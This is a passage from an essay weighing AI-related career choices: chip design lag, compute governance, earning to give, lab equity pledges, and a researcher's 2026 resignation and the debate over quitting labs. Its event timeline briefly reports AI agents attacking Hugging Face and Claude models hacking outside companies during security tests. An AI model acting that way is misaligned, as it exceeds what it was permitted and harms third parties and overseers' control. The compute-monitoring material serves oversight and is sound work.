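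Shortages also make performance per dollar a less reliable guide. CNAS reports that renting an H100 cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier, despite the chip's age. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year uses sales only up to the end of 2025, so it misses most of the shortage. Some of the apparent savings from custom chips also come from avoiding Nvidia's profit margin. In Epoch AI's data, one of Google's chips does about 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but this compares what Google pays its manufacturing partners with what Nvidia charges its customers. An engineer who helps a lab avoid Nvidia's margin saves the lab money without necessarily adding to the world's computing power.

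### The lag from design to use

A capabilities researcher's idea can improve a model within months, but a chip takes longer even when everything goes well. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI began to assemble its chip team in mid-2024 and sent the finished design to the factory about 16 months later. OpenAI (2026) measures from the initial design and reports nine months, which it believes is the fastest development of any advanced custom chip. It says its own AI models helped.

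Production then takes months. For chips made in 2025, Epoch AI estimated that factories made the processors about 16 weeks before shipment and packaged them about eight weeks before. Another of its estimates assumes a further three months between a chip's sale and first use. OpenAI planned to start using its Jalapeño chip at the end of 2026 but expected to have large numbers only in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). It wants its custom chips to supply 10 gigawatts' worth of computing by 2029.

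The planned first use was therefore about two and a half years after the project started. For work done just before the design went to the factory, the wait was about 14 months. If a designer works steadily until transformative AI arrives after T years, and each piece of work takes L years to reach a data centre, the fraction of the work that gets there in time is 1 − L/T.

| Years until transformative AI (illustrative) | Early design work in use by then (L = 2.5) | Late design work in use by then (L = 1.2) |
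|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 40% |
| 3 | 17% | 60% |
| 5 | 50% | 76% |
| 10 | 75% | 88% |

Anyone who expects transformative AI within two years can assume that early work on a new chip will have almost no effect on when it arrives. A recruit who improves an existing design may have more effect. In August 2026, OpenAI's second chip was already at an advanced stage, and the company had begun work on a third. AI may also speed up chip development by doing more of the design and testing, but it can't do much to shorten the years needed to build a factory.

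### Whether more hardware makes progress sudden

Once installed, chips stay useful for years. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. If someone discovered a much better algorithm in that time, developers could immediately run it on this overhang of installed hardware. People who fear a sudden jump in AI capabilities therefore have a reason not to design chips.

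An engineer who worked on AI chips argued the opposite in a discussion of Sam Altman's ambition to spend up to $7 trillion on many more chip factories. The engineer imagined investors ignoring AI for 20 years while the price of computation halved every two and a half years. Computing power that once cost $7 trillion would then cost $27 billion, and the first people to train a large model might make a dangerous one without any warning. If companies instead used every new chip immediately, developers could find problems as their models grew. The engineer also thought chips built for today's models probably couldn't run a very different kind of AI.

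A critic replied that investors are not ignoring AI, so the useful comparison is between today's world with and without the extra factories. Factories make whatever chips are most profitable, including flexible ones. Adding factories also lowers the price of chips that can run other kinds of AI, because existing factories switch to making more of them.

The critic's comparison is the right one for somebody choosing a job, because one more designer adds to the supply of computing power in a world already investing heavily. Specialised chips offer some protection against a completely new kind of AI, but companies have reasons to keep their chips flexible. OpenAI, for example, designed Jalapeño to run all large language models, including other companies' models.

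### Using hardware skills to reduce risk

Engineers can also use their knowledge of chips to help governments restrain AI by regulating chips, which people in AI policy call compute governance. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so inspectors can count and trace them much more easily than software or ideas. In its career review *AI hardware*, the charity 80,000 Hours says that people who already have hardware expertise should consider compute governance one of their best options.

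In mid-2023, the review's author counted 3 to 12 people who were motivated by existential risk and worked full-time on hardware-focused forecasts of AI progress, plus 10 to 20 in other parts of compute governance. One newcomer would have made these two groups combined 3% to 8% larger, compared with about 0.003% for Nvidia's current research and development staff. The author made the count by asking around, and it is now more than three years old.

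The technical work includes designing security features that can prove where a chip is or what its owner is using it for. To check a chip's location, a trusted computer could send it a random number, which the chip would sign with a secret key that its owner can't copy. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a correct reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the computer.

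Such a check would help enforce export limits. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's AI computing power. In May 2026 CNAS recommended location checks and stronger controls on high-bandwidth memory to make smuggling harder.

An agreement to slow AI down would need more than location checks, because a chip in a permitted country can still be used to train a forbidden model. Inspectors would have to find out how much computation a company used and whether it went into one large training run. The researcher Yonadav Shavit has proposed a way to monitor this. Secure chips could also let rival labs check each other's promises without revealing their models, which could ease the mistrust that makes each lab afraid to slow down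 first.

The work can also do harm. 80,000 Hours warns that restricting access to chips could increase tension between countries or concentrate power in a few hands. Governments might abuse tools for monitoring computation, and companies could lose privacy. Hardware research could also make chips cheaper as a side effect. The charity advises people to discuss their plans with policy specialists before they start.

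It is harder to judge how many more people the field needs. In 2023, researchers told the charity that there was a strong need for hardware expertise, but they were unsure whether this meant many more experts or only a few, and whether the need would last five years. In an earlier online discussion, a researcher who forecast hardware trends described struggling to get experts' time and said that most of the experts they met knew one narrow subject very well but had thought little about the larger questions. Chip policy has become more prominent since then, but think tank recommendations don't themselves create jobs, and the charity wasn't sure that governments were ready to hire hardware experts directly.

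### A job at Nvidia, in a lab or in policy

Nvidia's chips supply over 66% of the AI computing power in use, so an engineer there learns about the hardware that most rules would have to cover. Three years of work by an average designer would make transformative AI arrive about eight minutes sooner, which offsets roughly six days of one safety worker's work. This speedup matters much less than the loss of three years that someone who already had enough experience could have spent working in policy.

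Another risk is that the engineer never leaves. 80,000 Hours regards industry jobs mainly as a way to gain skills and contacts, and warns that high pay can make it hard to move to more useful work. It suggests saving more than usual or donating everything above a fixed income, so a later pay cut is easier to accept.

A lab's own chip team works much more closely with the people who train models. OpenAI's *ML Research Engineer*, an advert for a hardware design job, offers $185,000 to $455,000 a year plus shares. The engineer would help choose the structure of future chips and test whether models still work well when the arithmetic uses fewer digits. This is very close to capabilities research, and on the most successful small team it might speed up AI just as much. But a senior member of such a team may have a real chance to argue for security features in the next chip. The researcher who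 forecast hardware trends thought small chip start-ups might also be much easier to influence than large companies, particularly for early employees.

Policy jobs usually pay less than either. 80,000 Hours names CNAS, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology among the think tanks that do this work. Experienced engineers can sometimes move straight into a senior post, while others may need a policy fellowship first. Engineers can also help by advising part-time, because researchers often need somebody to tell them whether a proposed rule would work on real chips.

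A new security feature has to go through the same design and production process as the rest of the chip. Someone who expects transformative AI within three years therefore has little time to get such a feature into use, but can still help governments find and monitor the roughly 20 million AI chips that the largest designers had shipped by late 2025.

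## Earning money and giving it away

Someone whose job has little to do with AI safety can still pay for other people to work on it. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* argues that a person who suits a high-paying job better than direct work on a problem may contribute more by donating. Donations might also make up for harm done by the donor's job. In the 2022 thread, one reader thought that someone in a job as remote from AI as compiler development would probably do more good than harm if they gave away even 1% of their income.

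### How much time 1% buys

Suppose a compiler engineer earns $300,000 and the whole safety field spends $300 million a year. Donating 1% of the salary, or $3,000, raises the field's budget by one part in 100,000. If the work grows in proportion, the donation buys 1/100,000 of a year of the whole field's work, or about five minutes. The donation more than offsets the job's effect if each year in the job brings transformative AI forward by less than five minutes.

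An average capabilities researcher brings it forward by about 70 minutes. On the same income, that researcher would have to give about 13%, or $40,000, to break even. In general, the donation needed is

D = k × A × F / 525,960

A is the acceleration in minutes per year of work, F is the field's yearly spending, and 525,960 is the number of minutes in a year. The factor k is the value of a minute lost just before transformative AI divided by the value of a minute of the work that the donation buys. If the two values are equal, k is 1. Larsen and colleagues expect the field to achieve much more per year just before transformative AI than it does now, which would make k larger.

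The figure of $300 million is badly out of date. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders that together expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, up from about $570 million in 2025. Several of the figures are guesses, and the total counts some money twice because funders give through one another. In 2017, all donors together gave around $9 million, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*.

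If the field spends $1.85 billion a year, or about $3,500 a minute, the engineer's $3,000 covers 51 seconds of its spending. The average capabilities researcher would have to donate $246,000 to break even, which is 82% of a $300,000 income. The table gives this researcher's break-even donation.

| Field's yearly spending (illustrative) | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $20,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 | $200,000 |
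| $570 million | $38,000 | $76,000 | $152,000 | $379,000 |
| $1.85 billion | $123,000 | $246,000 | $492,000 | $1.2 million |
| $5 billion | $333,000 | $665,000 | $1.3 million | $3.3 million |

The required donation rises with the field's size because each minute of earlier arrival takes time from more people.

For 2026, $246,000 is probably too high, since many of this year's grants pay for work in later years. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a two-year grant to Redwood Research and a three-year grant to Epoch AI. Estimating from the cost of hiring gives a lower figure. An average capabilities researcher cancels 0.15 of a safety worker's year, which costs about $73,000 if a safety worker costs $500,000 a year. But that fraction is based on a 2025 headcount, and the cost doubles if the field has doubled since. With k at 1, the average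 capabilities researcher probably has to give between $73,000 and $246,000 a year.

### Jobs that speed AI up less

The estimate is much smaller for a compiler engineer. If compilers account for 1% of AI progress and 10,000 engineers share the credit equally, each brings transformative AI forward by about 32 seconds a year. The next table converts this and the earlier estimates for other jobs into money, without adjusting for the chance that someone else would do the job instead.

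| Job (illustrative) | Acceleration per year | Break-even at 2025 spending | Break-even at 2026 spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler engineer | 32 seconds | $570 | $1,850 |
| AI chip designer | 2.6 minutes | $2,800 | $9,100 |
| Builder of expensive training environments | 26 minutes | $28,000 | $91,000 |
| Builder of a widely used AI framework | 42 minutes | $46,000 | $148,000 |
| Average capabilities researcher | 70 minutes | $76,000 | $246,000 |
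| Researcher with 50 times the average effect | 58 hours | $3.8 million | $12.2 million |

So the reader was right about ordinary compilers, where $3,000 is enough even at 2026 spending. Someone who writes compilers for AI chips does work much closer to a framework builder's and might have to give 15–49% of a $300,000 income. An AI chip designer would need to give 1–3%.

The most exceptional researchers speed up AI so much that donations from an ordinary salary could never offset it, but they earn far more than that. Meta offered one researcher about $250 million over four years, enough to donate $12.2 million a year five times over.

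### Pay, shares and pledges at the labs

Less famous researchers can often afford to break even too. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reported in 2025 that Microsoft was offering top engineers salaries above $400,000, plus nearly $2 million in shares when they joined. If the shares are spread over four years, that is about $900,000 a year, and the $246,000 needed to break even is 27% of it.

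Anthropic's staff have gained far more from shares than from salaries. In May 2025, the company let people who had worked there for at least two years sell back up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Anthropic was then worth $61.5 billion. When it listed on the stock market in November 2026, it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company's value had risen 24-fold, but the value of each share had risen less because the company had also issued new ones.

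All seven of Anthropic's cofounders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Fortune (2026) reported in January that each was worth about $3.7 billion, so the pledges totaled about $21 billion. At the listing price, they totaled $112 billion.

Other staff have also pledged shares. The company adds three shares for each one a longer-serving employee gives and one for each one a newer employee gives. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports TechCrunch's estimate that staff may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company may add $53 billion. The staff pledges average $4.3 million per employee across 5,300 employees, though a few large ones may account for most of the total. An employee with the three-to-one match can direct $246,000 to safety work by giving shares worth $61,500.

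Most of this money has not reached any charity. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* notes that the founders can withdraw their promises, and that the share price fell below the listing price within days. The philanthropy historian Benjamin Soskis told reporters that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes. Dagens PS also cites a Financial Times report that more than 60 current and former Anthropic staff have pledged at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can, an organisation that collects such pledges. That number is equal to about 1% of the present workforce, so regular large donations are still rare there.

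OpenAI's staff have had fewer chances to give. The company held donation rounds in 2021 and 2022, but its next one came about 18 months late, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025). Staff then had little time to decide how much to give.

Much of the new money will also go to other causes. Charities that work on poverty and animal welfare are preparing for donations from Anthropic's staff. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that giving connected to the leading AI companies could reach $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, narrows estimates like this by asking how much of the wealth donors can sell, how quickly they will pay it out and what share will go to AI safety. If 5% of Ransohoff's lower figure went to safety, the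 field's funding would double, and so would the donation an average capabilities researcher needs to make to break even.

### Whether money or people are scarcer

The break-even calculations assume that an extra dollar buys as much safety work as an average dollar. It buys less if safety organisations already have money they can't use.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, suggests that the field is short of people. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone. It says that its own staff's time is the main limit on what it achieves, and that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". According to 80,000 Hours, Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first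 year, and possibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, he says, the money usually goes unspent for another year.

Coefficient was recruiting grantmakers when Muehlhauser made that argument, and it is the main funder of 80,000 Hours. A critic found the claim puzzling and named five organisations that could use an extra $10 million well. The critic also pointed out that another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, hires experienced members of the community for a month or two to decide on grants worth millions. Coefficient's shortage of grantmakers may come partly from how it hires and how much checking it wants before it pays. It has since shortened its investigations and approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation.

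Small projects still lack money. In a round that closed in July 2026, the website grantmaking.ai received 581 applications, and reviewers endorsed 91 of them. Its $1 million paid for 33 projects at an average of about $30,000. Funding another 58 at the same average would have cost less than $1.8 million. Even the compiler engineer's $3,000 can pay for something useful. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made 1,181 rapid grants, averaging just under $3,000, to people working on AI safety or biosecurity.

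Money can also attract people. Coefficient encourages the organisations it funds to pay higher salaries to compete for the best staff. BlueDot's grants for people moving into safety or biosecurity average about $59,000. A grant that persuaded an average capabilities researcher to switch to safety would prevent 70 minutes of acceleration a year and add a safety researcher, and it would cost less than the lowest break-even estimate. But most recipients probably come from other jobs, and some would have switched without a grant.

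Extra pay helps less when too few people have the right experience. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts on hiring, finds that training programmes bring in plenty of young technical researchers but that the field lacks senior people to supervise them. Donors can quickly fund another junior researcher, but senior researchers take years to develop.

An ordinary donor's gift to a well-known organisation may only replace money that Coefficient would otherwise have given. But donors who know the field well enough to find a good small project also supply judgement, which large funders say they lack.

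### Comparing a donation with a job

Anyone who could work in safety should compare how much they could donate with how much a safety organisation would lose without them. The organisation can estimate that loss by asking how much money it would give up to have this person for a year, at the usual salary, rather than the next-best candidate or an empty post. This amount already accounts for pay and replaceability. If it is larger than the donation the person could make from another job, they should usually do the direct work.

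Suppose an organisation would give up $200,000 to have a particular researcher. The table compares that case with three ways of earning to give, using 2026 spending to put a dollar value on how much each job speeds up AI.

| Other job (illustrative) | Yearly donation | Cost of the acceleration | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job unrelated to AI | $100,000 | None | $100,000 |
| AI chip designer | $100,000 | $9,100 | $90,900 |
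| Average capabilities researcher | $300,000 | $246,000 | $54,000 |

The researcher would do the most good in safety work, even though the capabilities job would allow the largest donation. If the organisation had an equally good second candidate and would give up only $20,000 to hire the researcher, any of the other jobs would be better. A chip designer who earned enough to give $300,000 would do more good than the researcher would in the safety job, even if the organisation would give up $200,000 to hire the researcher.

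The best published evidence of what a hire is worth is about grantmakers. If a new grantmaker gets $30 million to good projects a year sooner, and a year's delay makes the money 10% less useful, the hire is worth about $3 million. If the delay makes the money 20% less useful, the hire is worth about $6 million, which very few people could donate every year. The value is lower if temporary grantmakers could have moved the same money, or if the new grantmaker chooses badly. Coefficient waits for applicants who know about AI safety and have good judgement about people, so this comparison is useful only to the few people it would hire.

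One long-standing donor worked at a large technology company to earn as much as possible for charity. In 2022 they left for a nonprofit, where they now build an early warning system for engineered pandemics. Their household donates a larger share of a smaller income, and much less in total, but the donor thinks the change was well worth it because many projects mainly need somebody dedicated to start them.

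### Whether money can undo the harm

Some people object that paying for something good doesn't make it right to do something bad. The objection is strongest when the donation helps different people from those the work hurts. A factory owner who poisons one town can't make amends by building a hospital in another. Here the harm and the benefit mostly fall on the same people, because everyone is affected both when faster AI progress leaves researchers less time to make AI safe and when donations fund more of their work.

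Donations can't make up for the time lost on problems that researchers have to solve one step at a time. And if the project a donor funds fails, the donor's job has still sped up AI.

Breaking even is also a low standard. A capabilities researcher who donates $246,000 may only offset the harm of their work, while someone who gives $10,000 from an unrelated job does some good. The researcher can claim credit for the donation only if they would have given less from a less harmful job.

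The commenter who told people to avoid nearly all work connected to AI didn't much object to people who already had the skills working at a capabilities lab to support themselves and their families, but did object to treating such a job as a plan for improving the world. Someone who takes the job for the pay and donates some of it isn't claiming that the job itself improves the world.

Sam Bankman-Fried is the best-known example of the danger of making money by any means in order to give it away. He was one of effective altruism's leading advocates and funders before a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud at his cryptocurrency business. Most well-paid jobs don't involve fraud, but donors who count only the good their money will do can easily overlook how they earn it.

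### What lab shares do to donors and charities

A donor who plans to give away all their shares in an AI lab still wants the shares to be worth more, and so does a charity that expects to receive them. If governments followed safety organisations' advice and stopped AI development for a year, the shares would probably fall, and any of those organisations that depend on them would lose income.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has a built-in financial incentive for the company to grow, because it holds 5% of the company's shares and can receive another 2% each time the company's value rises by more than half the listing price. Its first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers.

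Donated lab shares could soon become a major source of funding for AI safety. If staff donate the full $76 billion, including the company's match, and charitable funds pay out 5% of it a year, a tenth of those payouts would give AI safety $380 million a year, a fifth of the field's expected funding for 2026. If the share price halved, this income would halve too.

Some organisations refuse money from major AI companies and their employees. The Astralis Foundation, which expects to mobilise about $100 million for AI safety in 2026, does so, and METR has a similar rule. Outsiders' donations are especially valuable to these organisations because richer donors at the labs can't replace them. Lab employees can reduce the problem by selling their shares as soon as they are allowed to and donating cash, so that the charity doesn't hold the stock.

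Because shares also make it harder to leave, 80,000 Hours tells lab employees to keep savings outside the company and to ask themselves regularly whether they could still go. Donors may find leaving harder than other employees do, because they can tell themselves that staying helps the charity. An average capabilities researcher who stays another six months for shares worth $1 million speeds up AI by 35 minutes, which costs about $123,000 to offset. If they give all the shares to safety work, staying looks clearly right. But the same calculation will also favour staying for the next batch of shares, so a person who relies on it may never leave. Setting a leaving date in advance avoids this.

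High pay doesn't fully explain who stays. According to TechRepublic, 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 64% at Meta, even though Anthropic refused to match Meta's largest offers. People who believe in their employer's mission may find it as hard to leave as people who are waiting for shares.

### Investing in AI companies to donate the gains

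A person can invest in an AI company instead of working for one, and give away the profit. The 2022 ranking put investing well below technical work, and the earlier estimate that each extra $1 million a lab receives speeds up AI by one or two minutes supports this. Even if the effect were five times as large, someone who invested $1 million could offset it by donating $35,000, or 3.5% of the investment. Buying shares from another investor speeds up AI less, because the company receives none of the money.

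The average is misleading for the first investors in a new lab, whose money may determine whether the lab exists. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient with his wife, Cari Tuna, was an early investor in Anthropic, and so was Bankman-Fried through his companies. An investor who helps found a lab shares responsibility for everything it later does, good and bad.

Investing is attractive partly because AI shares should rise most if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work is most urgent. But other donors' shares rise at the same time, so the field's funding grows and each dollar buys a smaller fraction of its work. The field's expected funding more than tripled from 2025 to 2026, so an investment also had to more than triple in that year to buy as large a fraction of the field's work as an immediate donation would have. Early Anthropic shares easily grew that much, but few investors can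 count on finding another company that does.

Coefficient thinks money that organisations receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years, because they need time to hire and expand. If transformative AI arrives before the investor sells, the money may come too late to help.

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit personally. Coefficient has gone further. According to Manifund, it normally gives its shares in the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in to the Against Malaria Foundation, so it has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect. By the end of 2027, Coefficient may have put several hundred million dollars into such companies. The arrangement protects its independence, but any gains will pay for malaria prevention rather than the safety work that would make up for lost time.

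## Quitting in public, or staying to press for change

Employees who think their lab is doing harm can also quit, give up their shares, and tell the public why. Jacob Coxon did this in September 2026, two months before his first Anthropic shares were due to vest. Within a week, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower progress. People worried about AI then argued for months about how much he had achieved and whether others should follow him.

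### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* reports that he moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously. He left after four months. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he told Axios that staff must stay six months before their shares vest, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

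On 8 September he wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 125 million views. He thought many people at OpenAI did not grasp how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

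Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of misconduct. He told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to beat a competitor, but that he feared what it would do as the pressure increased. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it faced, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not decide on their own whether to build such systems.

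He left the industry, but he didn't tell every researcher to do the same. His thread, which appears in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, ended by asking lab researchers to stop telling themselves that it would all happen anyway, and to use the moment to demand different conditions. He was hopeful that American labs could agree to slow down, because the attack on Hugging Face had frightened them. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might require a temporary ban on improving models.

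Two senior colleagues publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried.

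The private reaction was just as warm. *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, a New York Times report by Isaac and Conger, describes messages from an Anthropic group chat. "It's what we've all been saying," one employee wrote. Another was glad that Coxon had taken the group chat public. Researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Google also discussed his posts, and some AI workers urged top executives to pause development.

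That week Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with permanent, employee-like access to each lab, common standards and limits among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Altman agreed the same day and promised OpenAI would let evaluators in too.

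### What had already begun

Coxon resigned during a series of alarming events. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, and Anderson Morris, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*, describe several that came before the resignation.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, and Claude models hack three companies during security tests |
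| July | More than 1,000 lab employees call for tools to slow AI development |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a model much more powerful than Astra |
| Early September | Anthropic discloses another case of a model hacking outside systems |
| 6 September | OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls for a coordinated slowdown and government action |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay, and Altman agrees with it |

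The earlier events probably prompted the executives' statements more than Coxon did. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he was convinced by the attack on Hugging Face and by how much faster AI had advanced since about the summer, including in its ability to help build the next generation of AI. Altman said in a post, reproduced in Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), that slowing down had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. An essay that opens a company to permanent inspection also probably takes more than four days to prepare. Coxon may have led Amodei to publish sooner, and he certainly gave him a larger audience.

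His effect on other employees is easier to see, because Hubinger and Marks were answering him. Their opinions were not new, but few people had heard a serving head of alignment science say that his own employer had no plan. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent saw a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI.

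The public was also ready to listen. The writer Jasmine Sun, on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, said the post had spread far beyond its usual audience, and that the singers Sheryl Crow and Maggie Rogers were posting about it. She also said the public was already furious about data centres in mid-August, when the Hugging Face attack was known but not yet a huge story. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Curve Bends You*, likewise gives joint credit to the attack, Coxon and the events around them.

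People disagree about how far the companies have slowed down. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the company would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date, that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October, and that its products kept coming out on schedule. It accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

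### One exit and a year of labour

Coxon's leaving the lab hardly matters by itself. If he was an average capabilities researcher, each further year of his work would have brought transformative AI forward by about 70 minutes, or 14 to 47 minutes after allowing for his replacement. His influence on other people could easily matter more.

Other research continued during Anthropic's six-week delay, so the company may have lost only one week of progress. If so, and if Anthropic makes a third of all frontier progress, transformative AI would arrive about 56 hours later. If Coxon's resignation made the delay two percentage points more likely, it postponed transformative AI by an expected 1.1 hours. That is nearly as large as the effect of a year of an average researcher's work. The table is illustrative and also covers larger slowdowns.

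| Slowdown | Resignation adds 0.5 points to its chance | Adds 2 points | Adds 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic loses a week (56 hours for the field) | 17 minutes | 1.1 hours | 5.6 hours |
| The whole field loses a month | 3.7 hours | 15 hours | 73 hours |
| The whole field loses a year | 44 hours | 175 hours | 877 hours |

Amodei hoped slowing down would add a year or two. If it adds one year, a two-percentage-point change in the probability of a slowdown equals 175 hours of expected delay, or about 22 years of one safety worker's time at the usual conversion rate.

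One person can have this much influence because many others already agree but don't know whether they can say so. The group chat messages show that Coxon's colleagues had already said to each other everything he told them. He showed them that someone could say it in public and that senior people would then back him up. Companies also have reason to take notice because, Wiblin argues, they are scared that their staff will decide the company is the bad guy, which would make it harder to keep and recruit the people they need.

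A public exit can also backfire. According to ChinaTalk, President Trump called the whole thing a conspiracy the week of Amodei's essay. If Coxon's fame made some politicians less willing to act, that counts against the hours in the table.

### Why later exits may matter less

Seven months before Coxon, Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Anthropic's safeguards research team with a public letter warning that the world was "in peril" from a series of connected crises. In *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, Landymore complained that the letter lacked specifics and noted that such departures often advertise the person leaving. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* quoted one reader who called the AI safety resignation letter "a distinct literary genre" and another who predicted that people would forget Sharma in a week.

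People had heard such warnings before and had become quick to suspect the motives behind them. Coxon avoided much of this suspicion because he had no shares in Anthropic to protect, and he named the companies and said plainly what he thought they were doing wrong. He also spoke soon after AI agents had attacked a real company.

Anyone who quits after him with the same message gives the public less new information. Suppose, for illustration, that the publicity from the first exit delays transformative AI by 70 minutes, and that each later exit has half the effect of the one before. The tenth would add about eight seconds, and the total delay from publicity would stay below 140 minutes however many people quit. Nearly all of the tenth person's effect would then come from the labour they withdraw and whatever they do next.

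Later resignations don't always get less publicity, though. Coxon resigned after many others had, and drew far more attention than Sharma. A later exit can still matter a lot if the person reveals something new or is much more senior. Some exits also do good without publicity. Joe Benton's move from Anthropic to METR, a couple of weeks before Coxon resigned, gave an understaffed evaluator another researcher.

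### The case against telling everyone to leave

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks too many people now tell worried employees to quit. In *Against SURA* he named the position he opposes "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his definition, which covers three groups:

- Companies whose leaders take the danger seriously must stop, even if they expect their rivals to keep racing.
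- Employees who take it seriously must quit, whether they work on capabilities or safety, and even if they think their company is better than its competitors.
- Countries that take it seriously must ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if other countries carry on.

Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but doubts it will happen. He expects a large share of the futures in which humanity survives to come from everything else, which he calls Plan C. As Vitalik Buterin describes Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), the careful companies are meant to race ahead and widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they would pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe. They would release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

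Plan C, the fallback, needs people inside the leading companies who understand the danger. If they have all resigned in protest, those companies may be no more careful than the ones behind them. Alexander therefore thinks SURA slightly raises the chance of a pause but ruins Plan C.

A small calculation shows what this argument depends on. Let a be the chance of a pause, v_A the chance of surviving with one, and v_C the chance of surviving without one. Suppose a wave of resignations raises a by x and lowers v_C by y. For small changes, it improves humanity's chances if

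x × (v_A − v_C) > y × (1 − a)

Alexander puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 25%. With illustrative values of 10% for a and 95% for v_A, that implies a v_C of about 73%. The table shows how much the resignations would have to raise the chance of a pause to make up for each percentage point they take off v_C.

| Chance of surviving without a pause | Rise in the chance of a pause needed |
|---|---|
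| 73% | 4.1 points |
| 50% | 2.0 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points |

Much of the dispute depends on how likely people think Plan C is to work. Those who expect it to go fairly well should worry about weakening it, while those who expect it to fail have little to lose by doing so. Alexander thinks a really good version would work more than 90% of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, told him it was "extremely wild" to expect a company to solve alignment alone with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

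### Whether an employee should go

Mowshowitz agrees that Plan C would suffer if every worried employee left, but each person decides only about their own job. He thinks a reasonable number of exits would probably help even Plan C, though he isn't sure. So y in the calculation may be zero or negative for the next few people who leave, in which case any rise in the chance of a pause is worth having. He considers it obvious that quitting a major lab while raising the alarm works.

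He also denies that people worried about AI have reached a consensus in favour of SURA, and thinks even a mild version is a minority position among them.

Alexander compared working at a lab with paying to use its models, since both help the company. Mowshowitz was appalled by the comparison, which he sees as another form of the argument that someone else would do it anyway. The earlier rough estimates support him. If $10 billion of investment brings advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, a customer who pays $240 a year brings it forward by at most 0.03 seconds. The average capabilities researcher brings it forward by 70 minutes, more than 140,000 times as much.

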